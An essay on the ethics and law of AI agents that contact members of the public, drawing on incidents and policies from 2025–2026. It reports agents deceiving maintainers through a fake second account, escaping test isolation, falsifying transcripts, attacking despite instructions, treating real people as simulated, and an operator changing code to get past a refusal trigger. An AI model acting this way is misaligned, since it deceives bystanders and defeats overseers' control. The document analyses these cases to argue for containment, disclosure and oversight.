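The agent's unplanned deception was in some ways worse than anything the Minnesota researchers did. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that covers about 34 hours of the agent's activity. The agent decided to post a supporting comment from its second account a few minutes after its own reply, so that the support would look independent. It then thanked the invented supporter for the "independent verification". When a suspicious user, apparently Sinan Can Demir, ran the code in an isolated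 environment, the agent briefly gained access to it.

Researchers who plan a lie know what is false and when to admit it, but AISI did not know that anyone was being deceived, so it could not step in. AISI neither chose nor wanted the lies, so it is less to blame for them than Wu and Lu were for theirs, but this did not make the myNetwork maintainer any safer.

AISI did not intend the attacks, but it should have foreseen them and bears some responsibility for the conditions in which they occurred. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safety filters. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

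But AISI could not have asked the maintainer for consent before the test, because the agent picked the project by mistake during the run.

### Containment when nobody planned the contact

When doctors deliberately infect volunteers in a medical challenge trial, they isolate them while they are infectious, to protect neighbours who never consented.

Sen and colleagues use the term "social challenge study" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or misinformation. They list sandboxes (closed test environments), platform moderation and limits on the rate of activity as online counterparts to isolation. The comparison fits safety tests particularly well because evaluators deliberately create conditions in which a model may do something dangerous.

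Containment therefore has to replace consent where contact is truly unintended. But operators should not call contact unintended if it was predictable. Sage told its agents to do kind things for a variety of people and gave them email accounts. It did not choose Rob Pike as a recipient, but anyone who read the goal and the list of tools could have predicted emails to strangers. An operator in that position should treat the contact as planned, and either get permission or remove the email accounts.

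Containment could not have made the Linux study acceptable either. Blocking the patches from being merged would have protected Linux users but not the maintainers, because the researchers were testing the maintainers and had to send them the patches to do it.

Instructions alone do not contain an agent. OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents how they could use the open internet. Clearer wording would probably have helped. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) describes a later AISI study that tested clearer wording in a simulation. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything but the listed local systems out of bounds, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

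Evaluators can't rely on an agent to recognise real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the incident was rerun in simulations, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

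AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default. An agent that needs to download tools could get them from an approved list without being able to open accounts or send email. Restricting access is not enough by itself, because OpenAI's agents had similarly narrow access and still broke into Hugging Face. A person or separate software must also watch the run and be able to stop it.

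### Community permission

Permission from a community suits agents better than individual consent. The moderators of r/science could approve an experiment for a forum of millions, and a project can publish one rule for all agents. Matplotlib had reserved an issue for human contributors before MJ Rathbun worked on it. Sen and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't get individual consent seek approval from the platform or its moderators, and suggest that individuals should still be able to opt out.

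The operator should personally ask a named maintainer for permission and keep the reply, because agents can misread an answer or invent one. Markovic reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. During the real incident, the agent left other agents a fake bot message saying that its malicious change had been approved and was ready to merge.

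Agents make the limits of permission more obvious. An agent that moves between 200 projects needs to follow 200 sets of rules, and approval from GitHub would not count as approval from each project. Email has no moderators, so for messages to private inboxes the operator has to rely on what the recipient has invited, such as bug reports at an address published for that purpose.

### Disclosure

Researchers conceal bots because people respond differently when they know they're dealing with one. Krafft and colleagues thought that most experiments using bots as confederates would involve some deception. In their view, a bot that tells someone it loves them is lying, and even a bot that upvotes random posts misleads people, since it has no preferences to express.

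They also noted a practical argument from economics, where researchers generally may not deceive participants. Economists worry more about damaging later studies than about the wrong done to each participant, because people who expect to be deceived stop behaving normally. Open-source projects face the same problem. Distrust of strangers' patches followed the Minnesota study, and a few more agents like miraholt31 could spread it.

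Most operators aren't running an experiment that disclosure could spoil, so they have little excuse for concealment. They should disclose both that the sender is an AI agent and who runs it. AI Village was much better at disclosing that its agents were AI than at disclosing who ran them. A bystander who wants the messages to stop mainly needs a way to reach the operator. Even an operator who wants to stay pseudonymous could provide an address that a person reads every day.

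It would be unwise to let the model decide whether to disclose that it is an AI. The email program can add a fixed notice to every message, and the operator can label the code account before the agent starts. RealityTest, a benchmark AISI published in June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. A truthful answer helps someone who already has doubts, but Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, so he had no reason to ask.

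Labels also leave some problems unsolved. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't address how AI accounts build credibility, and they want audits to examine this too. Sage's agents told charities and journalists about partnerships that did not exist, and those claims would still have been false if the agents had signed their messages accurately.

### Prior review

An ethics committee can't read an agent's messages in advance, but it could ask which accounts the agent can use, how many people it can contact in a day, who receives an alarm at night, and how that person would shut it down. Before the UK test, these questions would have been more useful than discussing what the agent was likely to write.

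Reviewers could also require a person to approve certain actions. Krafft and colleagues suggested this kind of partial supervision for sensitive research, citing a study of how Twitter users responded to criticism for using racial slurs. Software found the users, and human supervision helped keep minors out of the study. An operator could likewise let an agent read code freely but hold any public post about a named person for approval. This rule would have given MJ Rathbun's operator a chance to stop the attack on Scott Shambaugh, though it would have worked only if the operator had read the post.

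Approval can also go out of date within days. MJ Rathbun could edit its own personality file, so a reviewer who had approved the file at the start might not have recognised it later. Sen and colleagues say that researchers need to keep reassessing risks in online studies because they can't predict or fully control what happens. An agent should likewise be reviewed again whenever it gets a new model or tool, or its instruction file changes.

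Review carries over only partly, because many operators have nobody to do it. A hobbyist can work through the questions a reviewer would ask alone, and probably should, but will tend to underestimate the trouble the agent causes other people.

### Volunteer time, with numbers

Doctors in a challenge trial use the lowest dose of a pathogen that will answer their question. Sen and colleagues want online researchers to similarly limit how often, how intensely and for how long people encounter something harmful. These limits matter more with agents, because an agent can keep writing patches long after a person working by hand would have run out of time or patience.

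If an operator has an agent send one small patch to each of 200 open-source projects, and a maintainer spends 20 minutes reviewing each patch, the reviews take about 67 hours of volunteer work. The operator might have spent an afternoon on all 200 patches.

Suppose the operator asks for permission first, each request takes two minutes to read and answer, and one project in four agrees. The operator could also stop after 20 patches, which would mean asking roughly 80 projects.

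| Approach | Requests | Patches | Volunteer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission, no cap | 0 | 200 | 67 hours |
| Permission, no cap | 200 | 50 | 23 hours |
| No permission, cap of 20 | 0 | 20 | 7 hours |
| Permission, cap of 20 | 80 | 20 | 9 hours |

The cap saves the most time. Asking permission as well takes almost three hours more, but the 20 reviews then go to people who agreed to do them. The 60 projects that refuse lose two minutes each. Published rules would be better still, because an operator could read them without taking up anyone else's time.

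Useful patches also save maintainers time. If each one saves an hour, the 200 unrequested patches save as much time as they take when a third of them are useful. With permission and a cap, almost half have to be useful, because the permission requests take time too. The cap makes this easier, since the operator can choose the best 20 patches to send. The operator could also check each patch first. At 20 minutes each, that would take less than seven hours for 20 patches but 67 hours for 200, as much time as the operator was asking of volunteers.

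These figures depend on the assumptions and cover only one operator. A dispute like the one over myNetwork would take far longer than 20 minutes. If 1,000 operators all asked politely and sent 20 patches each, volunteers would still spend more than 9,000 hours on them. Popular projects therefore need their own limits on the number of agent submissions they accept, in addition to any limits operators set for themselves.

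Follow-up messages are easier to restrict. Krafft and colleagues praised an experiment in which bots recruited volunteers for activism on Twitter, partly because its researchers did not keep messaging people who had never responded. An operator can set the same rule in software, so that the agent writes once and then waits for a reply.

### Debriefing and repair

A maintainer who receives an honest patch from a labelled agent does not need a debriefing, because there is nothing left to reveal. If the agent has lied or caused damage, the operator should stop it, tell the people affected, and undo whatever they still can. The agent MJ Rathbun apologised but left its attack online, which is a good reason for a person to take charge of the repair.

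In some ways an operator can find the people affected more easily than a researcher can, since software usually records every message it sends. Given OpenAI's experience with falsified transcripts, an operator should check those records against the email provider's or the platform's. But an anonymous operator may not try to find anyone. GitHub can delete an abandoned agent's posts, but it can't explain what the operator was trying to do.

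Sen and colleagues extend debriefing to third parties, which in the UK case would include people who had followed the public argument without joining in. Krafft and colleagues proposed announcing the deception on the bot's profile once an experiment ends. This is sensible for minor cases, because a puzzled reader is likely to look there and nobody gets another unwanted message. It is not enough for someone whose computer might be infected, who needs to be told directly and quickly.

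### Would these rules be too strict?

The fact that agents are ordinary products is a good argument against requiring consent for every contact, but not against requiring containment and disclosure. Nobody asks strangers for consent before using an email program, and a company does not need an ethics committee to launch one. But bystanders are not the product's customers, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a different one. Similarly, drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent, but we expect cars to have brakes and number plates. Containment and disclosure are the equivalents for agents.

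People can write to strangers without asking permission, as a person could have done by sending Guido van Rossum a thank-you note on Christmas Day. That freedom works tolerably well because writing takes effort and the writer may get an unpleasant reply, but neither does much to restrain an operator who isn't reading the agent's email.

The rule that bots should behave like ordinary users is of limited help here, because if enough agents send unrequested emails, such emails become ordinary and the rule permits more of them. It would be better to compare agents' messages with the number and kind that people would receive from other people. Each patch in the worked example might pass that test, but one sender approaching 200 projects in an afternoon would not.

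The most serious objection is that strict rules would leave real-world risks unstudied. AISI learned something important from an accident that its own rules would now try to prevent. Simulations can replace much of this work, though. In the study that Markovic describes, AISI got a useful comparison between models without touching any live system. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

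A model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation, and AISI called this the main limitation of those results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right, since the model in the real incident treated real people as part of the test. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed it was being tested.

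Simulations also work only if somebody thinks of the right situation to simulate. AISI said that information from earlier incidents had been valuable, and that finding failures no previous model has shown remains an open problem. Some failures will therefore probably appear first outside the laboratory. Evaluators could look for them with the kind of partial consent that would have suited the Reddit study. Maintainers of a few projects would agree that some contributors might be agents with false identities, and a colleague who knew the plan would block anything harmful. If an agent fooled these volunteers despite the warning, that would be strong evidence of a danger to everyone else, but an agent that failed might still fool a maintainer who had not been warned.

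## What the law requires when AI agents deal with the public

An operator who ignores every safeguard in the previous section may not be breaking any law. Legislators wrote most of the rules closest to those safeguards for other groups, such as government-funded scientists or companies that sell AI systems. Whether a rule applies to a particular operator often depends on how the law defines a term.

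### Research law in the United States

The Common Rule mainly binds those who take US federal money for research, and a university that breaks it can lose its grant. Many universities choose to hold all their research to similar standards. A company that pays for its own experiment is usually outside the rule unless it is testing something like a drug or a medical device. Most private operators have no federal funding and are not doing research as the rule defines it, and either fact alone would usually put them outside the rule.

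Since 2002, Maryland's Health-General Code has required all research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, no matter who pays for it. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a study that breaks the law. In 2014 two Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken it and asked the attorney general to act. No enforcement action seems to have followed.

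Their argument was strongest against Facebook, which had published its results in a scientific journal. Maryland uses the federal definition of research, a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company can say that a test meant only to improve its own product is not research. The definition also excludes what most agent operators do. MJ Rathbun's operator called the agent a social experiment but did not investigate anything systematically, and any knowledge gained would have been about the agent. AI Village is more systematic, but Sage could say that it studies the agents and not the people they email.

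### What the EU requires agents to disclose

The EU's AI Act is much closer to a general disclosure rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the consolidated text of Article 50(1), which covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name.

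The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the transparency duty to agents that manage correspondence, write code or post on social media. A single email can count as an interaction, even if the AI starts it, provided that the person could answer and the system could respond. AI Village's thank-you notes would therefore probably count, even the one with "no reply needed" in the subject line. The duty does not apply to an operator who properly reviews each draft and sends it personally.

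The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for, which is what Scott Shambaugh needed to know. This has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding. A court might therefore decline to enforce this further disclosure.

A bigger weakness is that the duty falls on the provider. The Act calls an operator who uses someone else's system a deployer, and Article 50(1) imposes no duty on deployers. Deployers do have to label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest, but a private person using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is exempt even from that. MJ Rathbun's operator might have qualified for the exemption, though nobody knows enough about them to be sure.

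Some operators may also be providers. The European Commission treats an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider, and the exemption for personal use does not cover providers. Article 50 also covers free, open-source AI systems, but not components alone. It is much less clear whether a hobbyist who installs OpenClaw and writes a personality file for it has developed a system or is only using one.

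Providers outside the EU have to comply if people in the EU receive the system's output, but the guidelines make allowance for use that is incidental or unforeseeable. An agent that collects addresses from public code records will eventually write to someone in Europe, but its provider could still argue that it never expected anyone to use the agent that way.

### Covert research under the AI Act

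Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is uncomfortably close to the Zurich study. Researchers build an AI system that talks to people to test whether they can tell it from a human, and the researchers don't have to disclose that it is AI.

If Article 50 had been in force in early 2025, and the Act had applied to the Zurich team, the researchers could have claimed this exemption because they had built their system of models and accounts only for the experiment. The models were commercial products, but the exemption covers systems as well as models, so I expect their system would still have qualified.

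Exempt research must still follow data protection law and research ethics standards. In effect, the Act leaves covert academic experiments to ethics committees, and Zurich's committee could only give advice.

Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, for which the Act has its own consent rules.

### Consent to real-world tests

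Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must send a plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

People must give informed consent before they take part in a test. The provider has to tell them its purpose, its expected duration and any inconvenience it may cause. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

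The AI Act's consent rule is stricter than the Common Rule in one respect. An American ethics board can waive consent if a study meets the waiver conditions, whereas the Act makes an exception only for law enforcement, and only when asking for consent would prevent the test. But the rule helps few of the people in this history, because thanking programmers and proposing code changes are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, and it is not clear that a stranger whom an agent contacts by mistake has participated.

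### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, three days after its publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the main disclosure duty. The rules were postponed because technical standards and national arrangements for them were running late, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

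| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output (Article 50(2)) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market, unchanged for newer ones |
| Consent to real-world tests (Articles 60 and 61) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
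| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The first three rules are therefore in force in December 2026, and the European Commission (2026) confirmed that regulators' enforcement powers began in August. The consent rules already apply to tests of high-risk systems, but the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear how much force the consent rules have until then.

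### California's bot law

California has had a bot disclosure law, SB 1001, since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about whether it is a bot, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell or buy something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

Most of the deception in the earlier cases falls outside these purposes. The Zurich accounts lied about being human, and about much else, but were not selling anything or campaigning in an election. The agent behind miraholt31 was trying to get a maintainer to approve its code. Yun, the iLands agent looking for its first $20, had a commercial purpose, but its emails disclosed that they came from an AI. The law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover a private email, even a deceptive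 sales pitch.

### Profiling and data protection

Data protection law often applies more widely, because it depends on what someone does with personal information, not on whether they are doing research. Under the EU's GDPR, profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as someone's interests or behaviour. The law gives extra protection to information about ethnic origin and political opinions, both of which the Zurich team used a model to guess from people's Reddit posts. The rules are looser for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but posting in public does not remove the protection altogether. Researchers also get some exemptions if they have suitable safeguards.

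The Zurich case shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible for the profiling. When Swissinfo reported on it, the canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, had not opened a formal investigation and did not know whom to investigate. The canton's data protection law covers public bodies such as the university, while Swiss federal law, which has its own commissioner, covers private individuals. So if the lead researcher had left the university before the experiment began, as the university claimed, the case might not have been Blonski's to investigate.

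The GDPR could also apply to some hobbyists whom the AI Act exempts. It exempts personal and household activities, but the EU's highest court held in 2003 that this exemption does not cover publishing someone's details on the open internet. An operator in the EU whose agent researched a maintainer and posted an attack like the one on Shambaugh would have trouble relying on the exemption.

### Whether incident reports would cover bystanders

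California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
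- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Rebuilding servers over a weekend and arguing with an invented programmer both fall far below that threshold.

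The fourth category might cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation and falsified transcripts during a test meant to measure their hacking, not their honesty. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even if the incident qualified, SB 53 would require OpenAI to report it to the state, but not to inform Hugging Face or the four account holders.

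New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but New York amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably exclude the same incidents as California's law. Both laws also apply to developers, whereas Sage, the UK AI Security Institute and MJ Rathbun's operator all used models that other organisations had trained.

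The EU's definition of a serious incident is somewhat broader. It includes death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful profiling might qualify. But the duty to report falls on the provider of a model that poses systemic risk, and that company may never learn what an operator's agent did to a member of the public.

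### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws that don't mention AI.

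The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it knowingly used a flawed environment without proper oversight. Public nuisance law broadly covers harm or interference that affects a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself.

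The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and that it admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is right, the public has heard about only a small share of these incidents, though many may have affected nobody outside the company.

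Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and said the company had strengthened its safeguards.

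In early December the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were untested. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond.

The suit could still do more for bystanders than the incident reporting laws, because neither of its claims requires a death or a billion dollars of damage. A similar suit would be harder to bring against a small operator. OpenAI had made public promises about safety that Bonta could call misleading, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator had made no promises. Harm to one maintainer is also unlikely to amount to a public nuisance. Civil penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover the cost of its clean-up.

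### Applying the laws to two cases

In the first case, which is hypothetical, a hobbyist in Ohio gives an agent an email account and asks it to thank open-source programmers. The agent emails 300 people, a few of them in Maryland, California and Germany, without mentioning that it is an AI. In the second case, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork.

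| Law | The hobbyist's emails | The UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | No, since this is not research | No, since no US agency was responsible for it |
| Maryland's law | No, for the same reason | No, since it had no evident link to Maryland |
| AI Act, disclosure | Possibly, for the agent's provider | Probably not, since the test system was not on the EU market |
| AI Act, consent to tests | No | No, since this was not a high-risk use |
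| California's bot law | No, since nothing is for sale | No, for the same reason |
| Data protection | Probably not | Possibly |
| SB 53 | No | Probably not |

The hobbyist very likely broke no law. The main US law on unwanted email, the CAN-SPAM Act, would not apply because it covers commercial messages. If the agent had offered each programmer a code review for $20, the hobbyist would have had to give a postal address, avoid misleading subject lines and let people opt out of further emails. The Act therefore gives people more protection from sales emails than from the same number of noncommercial ones.

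If a federally funded university sent the thank-you notes to study how people respond, the Common Rule would apply, and an ethics board would have to decide whether to waive consent. But because the agent would exist only for research, the university might be exempt from the AI Act's disclosure duty, and the programmers in Germany could lose the right to know that they were dealing with AI.

Data protection law seems most likely to apply to the UK test. AISI reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers before it tried to deceive them, and British law requires a good reason for collecting information about people. But it is unclear whether an organisation is responsible for data collection it never decided on. Criminal law is hard to apply for a similar reason. Britain's main computer crime offences require a person to know that the access or interference is unauthorised, and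 nobody at the institute knew that the agent was attacking a real project.

The maintainer could in theory sue for negligence, since the institute had given a capable agent open internet access without monitoring it. But the maintainer stopped the attack, and courts seldom compensate people for lost time or annoyance alone. If the malicious code had damaged users' computers, some of those users might have had a much stronger claim than the maintainer.

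None of these laws clearly required the institute to tell the maintainer what had happened. It did so anyway, and also briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the attack, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The only confirmed breach is of GitHub's terms of service.

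## Which institutions could enforce consent and disclosure

GitHub could act on that breach without going to court or proving damage. But its authority covered only its own site, so it could do nothing about the deceptive emails the same agent had sent.

Other institutions that might protect bystanders have limits too. They may learn of an agent too late, lack authority over its operator, or be unable to stop the agent. Some are too close to the operator to judge fairly, and all of them need someone to pay for enforcement.

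| Institution | Learns in time? | Authority over the operator? | Can stop the agent? | Independent? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees | Yes, if the operator applies | Only over their own institution's researchers | Some can refuse a study | Partly | The university |
| Journals and conferences | No | Only over authors | No | Mostly | Reviewers, often unpaid |
| Communities | Often, if the agent is noticeable | No, only over its accounts | On their own pages | Yes | Volunteers |
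| Hosting platforms | Sometimes | Through their terms of service | On their own sites | Usually | The platform |
| AI developers | Potentially, from usage records | Over their customers | Yes, if they host the model | Not when they run the agent | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | If they have access | No | No | Partly | Varies |
| Regulators and courts | Rarely | Yes, if they can identify the operator | Yes, by order | Yes | Taxpayers and the parties |

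Ethics committees have the best timing because they can ask questions before anyone receives a message, but they review only what people submit to them. The University of Minnesota's board saw the Linux study after it was over, the University of Zurich's committee could only advise, and a hobbyist running an agent has no committee. Conferences act even later, and the threat of rejection doesn't deter people who don't plan to publish. In practice, the people who receive the agents' work do much of the enforcement.

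### Open-source rules on AI contributions

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* forbids bots and agents from interacting directly with the project, including by proposing changes, commenting or opening issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). People may use AI to understand existing code, get ideas or proofread their writing. They may submit AI output only if they fully understand it and have checked that the approach is right, and they may not take on problems they couldn't solve without AI. The form for proposing a change includes a section for disclosing AI use. Maintainers may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

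Publishing a rule does not ensure that anyone reads it. Larson (2026) pointed out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that matplotlib had a clear AI policy when the AI agent MJ Rathbun submitted its proposal. The agent's operator could have read the policy in a few minutes. In its apology, the agent promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing", according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

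The requirement that a human understand each contribution shifts some of the checking from volunteers to the sender. Maintainers can also use it as a rough test by asking the contributor to explain the code. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people who now submit security reports can't answer follow-up questions. The test will probably get less useful as models improve, since an operator can pass the question to the agent and send back a fluent answer. The agent behind miraholt31 had an explanation ready when Sinan Can Demir challenged it. Even so, the rule makes clear who is responsible if the code is bad.

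Other projects have written their own versions:

- NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to disclose AI use and to be able to explain both their own code and the existing code around it. They may not use AI to generate comments or descriptions automatically.
- FiPy's *AI Policy*, for a scientific package from the US standards agency NIST, requires people to name the tool and identify the parts it wrote. A human has to respond to reviewers and can't leave an agent to do so unsupervised.
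- silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids AI on issues marked as easy, because the point of those issues is for a person to learn by solving them.
- The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars people from using agents to automate contributions, and encourages maintainers to reject work that they suspect breaks the policy.

The Carpentries also received one of AI Village's thank-you notes, which its contribution policy would not have covered because the note was an email.

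Projects also copy one another's policies. In February 2026, Matteo Golin called a vote on adding matplotlib's policy almost word for word to the contributing guide of NuttX, an open-source operating system. Another developer suggested a softer version that would warn people about low-value contributions from agents and allow bans, but still allow good contributions. Under that version, a maintainer has to review a contribution before deciding that it has little value, whereas a flat ban on agents lets maintainers close a proposal without studying the code, provided they can tell that an agent sent it.

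In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about the code for OpenStreetMap's website, Paul Norman (2026) made the more basic objection that documents "will only help those willing to be helped". Norman had considered being stricter about proposals that fail the project's automated tests, but found that most AI-written proposals pass them.

### What enforcement costs volunteers

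Robinson estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three security reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. A batch of 100 would take 200 to 800 hours, far longer than reviewing 100 small patches.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed the project. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate; Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, put the earlier share at 15%. After a month's break, curl accepted reports again through the security company HackerOne, but without payment. Ending rewards works even against operators nobody can identify, because someone who sends out an agent to earn money has no reason to target a project that doesn't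 pay. However, it also leaves honest researchers unpaid.

These estimates of quality are from 2025 and early 2026, and models have become much better at finding flaws since then. Axios reported in early 2026 that the security company Aisle had already used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. If more reports are correct, a project that bans agents will miss more real flaws, but volunteers still need time to check and fix each one. A project could shift some of that work to operators by accepting reports only from those who include a tested fix and agree to answer questions.

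### GitHub's controls and terms

GitHub acknowledged in early 2026 that the effort needed to contribute was no longer filtering contributions as well as it had. On February 13, it let maintainers turn off pull requests (proposed changes) or accept them only from collaborators, who already have special access (GitHub, 2026). Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reports that in June GitHub added a way to limit open pull requests from people without permission to change the code. At the end of that month, GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues. The restriction applies even to issues that people create through Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant (GitHub, 2026).

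The main advantage of these settings is that nobody has to decide whether an account belongs to an agent, but that is also why they exclude human newcomers. Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, called pull requests the fundamental thing that made GitHub popular and expected more projects to close them off. Limiting the number of pull requests does less damage than banning them completely, because a newcomer with one good fix can still send it.

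GitHub's *Terms of Service* go further than its settings by assigning responsibility for what an agent does. A human must create each account and is responsible for anything that happens when it is used. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a May 2026 clause that bars bots from registering accounts, and records another that allows each person one free machine account in addition to a personal one. An operator can therefore legitimately give an agent its own account, but the agent in the UK test broke the rules by opening accounts for itself.

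The person responsible to GitHub for an agent's account may still be anonymous to everyone else. Scott Shambaugh had to publicly ask MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward. GitHub already has every account holder's email address, so it could forward complaints about an agent to the account holder and suspend the account if nobody replies within a day or two. This would fix part of the problem without publishing anyone's name. GitHub's commercial interest in AI coding tools is a reason for it to publish how many complaints it receives and what it does about them.

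### Wikipedia's approval system

Wikipedia had a procedure for bots long before language models. Its bot policy requires them to be harmless and useful, to use an account separate from their operator's, and to have approval. A group of editors supervises approvals on behalf of the community. The policy thus requires both community permission and disclosure, whether the operator is a hobbyist or a university.

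The rules on AI-written text are newer and stricter. On March 20, 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. People may still use them to translate articles from other languages and to suggest improvements to their own writing. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and support was overwhelming, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, was partly worried about agents, which can "run wild 24 hours per day". The German-language Wikipedia had already passed a broader ban with almost two-thirds of the vote, heise reports in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

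Two weeks earlier, in the first week of March, when the older rules still applied, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles related to AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on March 6. The account admitted to being an agent that ran on Claude through OpenClaw. One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude, after which the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

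The agent could still write on its own discussion page. When an editor asked about its purpose some days later, it returned and gave what it said was its operator's full name. An editor posted the string again, but the string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent accused the editor of harassment, and Wikipedia removed its access to the discussion page too. Gizmodo reports that the agent wrote on its blog that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made changes without human approval.

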